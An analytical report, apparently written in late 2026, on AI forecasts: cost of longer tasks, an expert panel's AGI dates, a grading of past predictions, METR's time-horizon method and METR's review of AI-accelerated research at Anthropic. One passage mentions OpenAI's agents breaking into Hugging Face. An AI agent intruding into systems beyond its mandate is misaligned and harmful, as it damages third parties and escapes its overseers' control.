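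Marcus doesn't accept that the doubling will continue. He calls that assumption the "trillion pound baby fallacy", because a baby that doubles its weight in four months doesn't keep growing at that rate. Energy or chips might run short, and methods that work for software may not suit messier problems. He attributes much of the recent progress to conventional tools attached to the models, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers. He therefore expects the largest gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

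The mathematical advances of autumn 2026 fit that expectation. They also show that success in checkable fields alone can have large consequences, since hacking is one of those fields and an attacker can tell whether an intrusion has worked. These results don't affect Marcus's definition of general intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he emphasises flexible performance in unfamiliar situations and cites a 2007 definition that Google DeepMind's Shane Legg helped write. Marcus and Legg could therefore accept the same test and still disagree about how close current models are to passing it.

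Some of the forecasters who expect the fastest progress have shared this doubt about reliability. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and members of the group behind *AI 2027* agreed that existing benchmarks would probably be saturated by 2028, but that AI would keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029 unless strong AGI arrived first. That condition matters more now because the AI Futures Project has moved its forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027.

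### The cost of longer tasks

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that models can do longer tasks and asks how much those tasks cost. METR lets each model use as much computing power as it needs to reach its best result. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used METR's chart of performance against spending to calculate an hourly rate, which is the cost of completing a task divided by the time a person would need for it.

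| Who does the work | On cheaper tasks | Near the limit of its ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40 an hour | $13 an hour |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $13 an hour, for 45-minute tasks | $120 an hour, for two-hour tasks |
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40 an hour | $350 an hour, for 90-minute tasks |
| Human software engineer | About $120 an hour | About $120 an hour |

Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord compares the leading systems to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible rather than what is practical. He calls the evidence moderate because the chart covers few models and METR may have overestimated OpenAI's prices.

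Ord's explanation for the rising costs involves reinforcement learning. On a mathematics competition, OpenAI's o1 model rose from about 20% to 80% when it could use 100 times as much computing power to answer, but only from about 33% to 66% when it received 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Because the second gain is roughly half the first, Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers need 10,000 times as much of this training (100 times 100) to match a hundredfold increase in computing power for answering. They could afford such increases at first because they started from very little, but soon most further gains will have to come from longer, more expensive answers.

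He had made a similar point about scaling in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, saying that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. If error is proportional to C^(−a), where C is computing power, then a is about 0.05, and ten times the computing power removes only about 11% of the error.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the best answer to Ord. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, agrees that new abilities are expensive at first, but finds that the price of any given ability then falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, because smaller models learn from larger ones, chips improve and models learn to reason more briefly. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 and another needed 5 million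 that December. At Epoch's rate, o3's $350 an hour would fall to $35 to $70 within a year, well below an engineer's wage. Epoch cautions that small models trained on the output of large ones can be brittle, and may look better on benchmarks than they are. It also considers Ord's 10,000-fold estimate shaky, since he had to read it off a few points on charts without numbered axes.

Cost is therefore a good reason to expect businesses to lag behind the frontier, perhaps by a year or so, but a weaker reason to expect dangerous uses to lag. An intelligence agency, or a developer trying to automate its own research, might be willing to pay several times an engineer's wage for a system that can work at any hour and run on thousands of machines.

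In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". METR's finding about Anthropic counts against the 2026 prediction, though Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Ord expects the larger slowdown to start in 2027, when OpenAI's Pachocki thinks a rush of advances may begin. Ord also warned that a benchmark that ignores cost could hide a slowdown, and that benchmarks exaggerate progress on other tasks because training concentrates on those a computer can score. In later essays, he writes that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and he has worked through the mathematics of an intelligence explosion.

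### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a large panel on AI. The panel began with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Narayanan, found that the vast majority of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were predicting. Roughly half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

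The institute conducted its survey on AGI from 20 April to 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that anyone can buy and that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Under this definition, falling short in a single profession would be enough to delay AGI, as would the costs that worry Ord. Legg's "minimal AGI" has a much lower threshold, so it could arrive many years earlier without contradicting the survey's forecasts.

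The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047 under the same assumption. These dates are earlier than they would be without that assumption. Multiplying the medians gives the experts an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which would pass 50% only in the later 2050s.

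The question also asks when people will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 and five years of argument about it should answer 2050. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a worse problem of this kind in an earlier round. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the closest match to reality. The institute reported those shares as if they were probabilities, then corrected the wording. The 2026 question asks for a probability directly.

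The panel's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be a "technology of the century" like electricity, the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. They gave another 35% chance that it would rank higher in historical importance. They had raised their estimates over the previous nine months.

The panel's dates are weaker evidence in December because the survey closed before the July attack, the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic. Also, while the survey was still open, METR's figure for Mythos Preview came close to what the experts had expected for the end of the year. They may have revised their forecasts since. But a panel can underestimate progress on software tasks and still be right about the decades it expects for every office profession, because those are very different forecasts.

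### Attention to harms that already exist

Other critics object to the scenarios themselves, regardless of when they are predicted to happen. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked together on a well-known critique of large language models, responded to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They wrote that it was dangerous to be distracted by a fantasy of utopia or apocalypse. They wanted regulators to address harms from companies' present conduct, including the exploitation of workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

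Critics who say that scenarios strengthen the companies that tell them are concerned with authority as well as money, since a developer that warns of losing control of its product also presents itself as the expert on what to do. *Against credulous AI hype*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, urges readers to treat the documents released with a new model as advertising, and criticises a commentator for repeating Anthropic's claims about Mythos's hacking ability with almost no analysis of his own. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, compare talk of AGI to alchemy, saying that its prophets write as if a single substance could dissolve every human institution and leave only progress behind. The computer scientist Cal Newport combines both complaints in the title of his post *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*.

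Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) suggests that the AI companies' June proposal for an optional slowdown is absurdly small if they believe a catastrophe is looming. Alongside this criticism, it discusses effects on how people think, create and relate to one another that don't depend on superintelligence.

The safety frameworks give this criticism some support, since a hiring system that quietly rejects thousands of qualified people can never cross a threshold, however many firms use it. But company frameworks are only part of a country's AI policy. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts strict requirements on high-risk uses of AI as well as on the largest models. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against drastic measures does not justify neglecting present harms either. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to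 laws on deepfakes, misinformation, lost jobs or environmental damage.

The events of 2026 have made it harder to call every scenario a fantasy. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they did present harm to a real company. The break-in doesn't weaken the complaint about concentrated power, which may be stronger now that the most capable models stay inside the companies that built them. The two sides' remedies also overlap, despite the dispute. An outside inspector with access to a developer's records could look for copied data and underpaid workers as well as signs of a misaligned model.

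## How earlier forecasts turned out

The target dates for some AI forecasts have passed, and others will pass soon. This section describes how the clearest forecasts stood in early December 2026.

| Who and when | What they predicted | What happened | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI beats people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025 | It did so in late 2022 | Public results |
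| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, of AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 | The contest's markers, for Google DeepMind's model |
| Musk, 2024 | AI is probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false | A forum writer's judgement |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Correct on any demanding definition | Wide agreement, no formal test |
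| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all within twelve | Over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Anthropic's own count |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet, with a few months left | Tests of judgement; Amodei's later dates |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the end of August 2025 | About 75% | Published scores |
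| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The pace of progress through 2025 | About 65% of that pace | The authors' own grading |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI said on 6 September that it had one | OpenAI's own measurements |
| Cotra, January 2026 | A 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 | At least 16 hours by May | METR's tests, which cannot measure much higher |

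### Code, interns and powerful AI

Amodei made his forecast about code in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute. In May, eight months after the later of his two dates for 90%, AI's share of the code at Anthropic was only a little over 80%. Yet in October 2025 he had said that the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic and at several companies it works with. Both figures could be accurate if he was thinking of particular teams or counting throwaway scripts, since the May figure covers only merged code, meaning code accepted into Anthropic's shared codebase. His forecast hadn't specified whose code he meant or how to count it, so he and his critics could disagree about whether it had come true. Still, he was much closer than anyone who expected little change, since AI's share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025.

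Whether OpenAI has built its "intern" also depends on the definition. OpenAI describes it as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to the September post of the same name, estimates that by October agents completed 35% of such tasks on their own. Human interns need supervision too, so the claim is fair on a generous reading. But anyone who expected a system to complete a three-day project alone would say that OpenAI missed its goal, because its agents usually can't finish one day's work unaided.

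In January 2026, Amodei forecast a "decent chance" of powerful AI by January 2028, which was later and less confident than the date Anthropic had given in advice to the White House. His definition of powerful AI comes with no test, so if Anthropic announced next spring that a model qualified because it had produced new mathematics, critics could reply that its research judgement was poor.

Eli Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a detailed forecast is less likely to come true than a vague one, but that even an unlikely one gives people a specific hypothesis to examine.

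### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* was detailed enough for its authors to grade. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. The shortfall had been visible for months. In August 2025, the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's finding that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. Another reader replied that one of the scenario's curves reached four hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes.

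The pace for AI's speed-up of research scored only 17%, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting point, as one of them explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts. *AI 2027* came out before a METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Replying to another reader, the AI Futures Project wrote that its estimate for early 2025 had therefore been too high. AI helped about as much in late 2025 as the authors had originally thought it did at the start of the year, so this measure showed almost no progress.

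By the same measure, reality was ahead of the scenario in November 2026. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and his colleagues estimated the lead at five months, and Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* also described the pace as several months ahead. Kokotajlo now says that the intelligence explosion will come in 2027 "after all", as quoted by Mother Jones. Admirers of the scenario can correctly cite the five-month lead and critics the 65% figure, but the 65% is the better guide to how the scenario did in 2025 because it averages several measures, while the five-month estimate is based on one.

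Kokotajlo made his name with the accuracy of his 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly all of it right. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is a sympathetic judge, but the post does list errors. AI won at Diplomacy three years earlier than Kokotajlo predicted, and American limits on chip exports to China came more than a year earlier. The rise in AI propaganda that he predicted did not happen.

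### Too low, too high and too low again

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament greatly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who predicted 2025 benchmark results nearer the time overestimated them, though not by enough to justify changing their views much.

Forecasts then went back to being too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon of any model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent acceleration was real. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December.

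Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has been surprised in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached about two hours. For 2026, according to Zvi, he expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that. Experts have been wrong about AI often enough to justify wide ranges, but moving every date earlier would not be enough to correct their forecasts.

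The boldest predictions for 2025 did worst. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that grades them, cites a programmer who was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year. It also lists a forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. No model did, but one miss is weak evidence against a forecast that left a 40% chance of failure.

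Sceptics who denied that AGI would arrive in 2025 were right, but that was an easy prediction. Their broader claims are harder to grade because many have no date. Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* has had its title quoted against him after almost every advance since. He replies that the essay was about the limits of scaling alone, and that recent progress supports his view that AI also needs conventional tools. That reading is possible, but it lets him count either a large improvement in AI or a stall as support for his thesis. Toby Ord's expectation that progress would slow a little in 2026 is a better sceptical forecast because it can be proved wrong, although most of the evidence so far is against it.

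### How METR measures a time horizon

Many of these forecasts refer to METR's time horizon. The name misleads people because the hours measure how long a task takes a skilled person, and the model may need far more or far less time.

METR has people complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to their success rates. If t is the time a person needs, the curve can take the form

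P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where P is the model's chance of success. H is the 50% time horizon, because P is one half when t equals H, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of H × 4^(−1/β).

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. This implies a shallow slope (β of about 0.6), meaning the model failed a fair number of short tasks and solved a fair number of long ones. The 80% horizon was less than a tenth of the 50% horizon, whereas it would have been about a third if the chance of failure had been the same in every minute of work.

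Time horizons have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of developers' computing budgets.

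The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, shows a similar rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch's data, and by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 in OpenAI's internal version. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. That rule comes from the same models that METR tested, so the agreement is not fully independent, but it suggests that the trend is not just a result of METR's choice of tasks.

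### Why the figures fail above 16 hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails about as often as it solves, and few of those are left. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and calls even the enlarged set "nearly saturated".

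Opus 4.6, for example, solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take a person under four minutes, and 94% of those that take between 16 minutes and about an hour. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that, given the second result, the first adds almost no information about the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That estimate depends almost entirely on the longest tasks. Cotra counts just 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. For many of the long tasks, METR also had to estimate how long a person would need instead of timing someone.

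The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the two ends are more than a year of progress apart. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or due to chance. Changing the tasks can also change the estimates a lot. For example, GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first report to about 3 hours on the enlarged task set.

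Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but Cotra doubts the measure would still mean the same thing. Debugging one failing test is a job for one person, while a month-long project can usually be split into pieces that several people do in parallel. If every long project were a collection of shorter ones, agents that reliably handled 80 hours of work could manage projects of any size, with some planning and others carrying out the pieces. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. One of her colleagues proposes measuring how long a large human team would need, which would capture difficulty that extra workers can't remove.

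Other objections apply to short tasks as well. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because METR's tasks are contrived and its human times come from a small, biased sample. METR itself lists several ways its tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or limit resources. These are good reasons not to assume that an AI with a 12-hour horizon can do any 12-hour job. They would matter less for the trend if the gap between tests and real work stayed constant.

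### METR's November update and real work

METR published a new set of tests on 20 November. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work requires judgement.

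In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A person has to mark each answer, experts may disagree about it, and a new research direction can take months to prove good or bad. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, so the abilities that are hardest to measure may also improve most slowly.

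Developers' records of their own work offer another check. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had expected some gap, because an expert who knows a codebase can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers it timed, but these gaps are much bigger. Naam also argues that the gaps are growing, because the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

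OpenAI emphasises a different result from its records. Between March and October, its agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's curve can reconcile the two accounts. If we represent each band by a task length near its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the curve puts OpenAI's 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

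This is a crude calculation from four percentages, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Still, it suggests that agents finish many more long tasks than they did in the spring but still fail a persistent share of short ones. That would be fast progress for a forecaster interested in what AI can do on a good attempt, but very little for an employer who needs dependable work.

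### Which forecasts did best

Forecasts that extended a benchmark trend have the best record. The trend that Cotra started from implied a time horizon of almost 20 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured at least 16 hours by May. The error was a matter of months, in a field where experts have disagreed by decades. Forecasts of systems that would work without help, or match people in every area, mostly predicted them too early. Reaching those milestones depends on what a model does worst, while its average benchmark score can rise even if its weaknesses remain.

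Economic forecasts have a mixed record. *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, but AI companies' revenue has been higher than it forecast, according to the comment on Second Thoughts. Customers were evidently willing to pay before anyone could measure a large gain in their output, so neither high nor low revenue is good evidence about productivity.

Forecasting benchmark scores accurately doesn't settle who is right about when AGI will arrive either. Epoch AI notes that people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when machines will match humans, because they disagree about how much the scores mean. It gives the example of the disagreement between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI.

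## Whether AI research can speed itself up

Better AI models help researchers build still better ones, but people disagree about whether each improvement speeds up research enough to produce a larger one. If it does, progress can keep accelerating even if the number of chips stays fixed. If good ideas become harder to find, or experiments have to wait for computing power, the speedup from AI levels off or fades.

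Chan and colleagues use r for the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. For progress to run away, r must exceed 1. Suppose AI does all the research. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort eventually makes software about 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can support 2.3 times the effort and the next round comes sooner. If r is 0.8, software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, and each round is weaker than the one before. People still direct the work today, so efficiency gains add less to research effort than this example assumes.

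Evidence that AI has already sped up research doesn't settle the dispute, because r could be above or below 1 even if the speedup is large.

### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". METR's Ajeya Cotra summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that AI caused the increase, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

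OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months running, it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also has two levels. At one, AI has sped up AI progress to substantially above its historical rate. At the other, AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

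A lasting doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI would cross Anthropic's line and probably count as "substantial" at Google DeepMind, but it would fall far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. A company using a test based on speed doesn't have to judge whether a model is as good as a researcher. But it needs several models before it can measure a change in pace, and by then those models have already been in use. Anthropic can act earlier because an expected doubling is enough to cross its line.

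### METR inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, adds that they saw measurements from text prediction and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for future models. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

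METR worked from records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

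Much of the change appears in models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The system card for Haiku 5.5, an earlier release, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace.

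The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the first explanation is right, part of the acceleration comes from starting scores that were too low.

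Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is much less clear how far this speedup carries over to open-ended work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

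According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that before AI helped, programming a single idea took a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that people now try many more. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" there.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power, whether for training or for experiments, would stop progress over the next 12 months. This is the most relevant finding on whether progress can compound, but METR's view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it has little confidence in its conclusion.

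### What outsiders cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which could remove any non-public information from the report, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of the bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

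Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that an exact account would be commercially sensitive and might give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster.

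The safety argument is reasonable, since a public list of what makes research faster would tend to speed up everyone's work. It also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. METR can at least say where it relied on hidden evidence, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future.

METR was also going to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The split matters because a faster loop is less dangerous if safety research speeds up with it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports figures that Anthropic has published itself. In one week of July, safety received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research,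 and about 12% of the portion used by AI-driven research. The company calls these estimates conservative and says that some safety work depends more on people than on computing power.

METR's second report of 5 November reviews what Anthropic said about automated research in its August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic still rated the risk "low", but with less confidence than before because the best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

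The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the document also called an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but it doesn't show how close the company was to two.

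In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

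This was the second time METR had criticized Anthropic's reporting on the subject. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey was too small and too crude to show much about risk. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of the research itself. METR now thinks this is happening.

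By the autumn Anthropic was describing the threshold differently to investors. It published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Cotra quotes the company's share-offering papers, which state that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A company has good reason to disclose risks in such a document, because investors can sue over omissions. The statement also appeals to some of those investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads "closing the loop" as the core of the business plan, with the company claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

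Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed the policy's threshold. That is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but a strict reading could lead to the opposite conclusion. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is less than double. The policy also compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much, and METR's comparison period may not include that rate. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against this policy.

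### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra was not involved in METR's assessment and did not see the hidden evidence. Working from its public conclusion, she estimates that if overall progress has doubled, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive, because their labour is only one of the things that drive progress.

The first step separates software from hardware. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training and on how efficiently the software uses it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the combination used to double three times a year, twice because of better software and once because of more hardware. At twice the pace it doubles six times a year. If hardware still supplies one of those doublings, software has to supply five, which is 2.5 times as many as before. In general, if a is the overall speed-up and c is the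 share of the earlier progress that came from hardware, software must speed up by

s = 1 + (a − 1) / (1 − c)

Cotra estimates s at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step separates labour from experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, and gives labour and computing power for experiments equal weight. If w is the weight on labour and nothing else changes, labour must speed up by

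L = s^(1/w)

When w is one half, L is s squared, so a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires labour to go 4 to 9 times as fast. In the example above, labour must go 2.5², or about 6.3, times as fast.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. After several months of fast progress, a company has used up easy improvements that it would otherwise have reached later, so each new one takes more work. Cotra therefore raises her estimate from 6.3 to about 10, which means the extra difficulty multiplies the labour required by about 1.6.

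The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out the last step.

| What changes | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (the example above) | 2.5x | 6.3x |
| Overall progress is 1.3 times the old rate | 1.45x | 2.1x |
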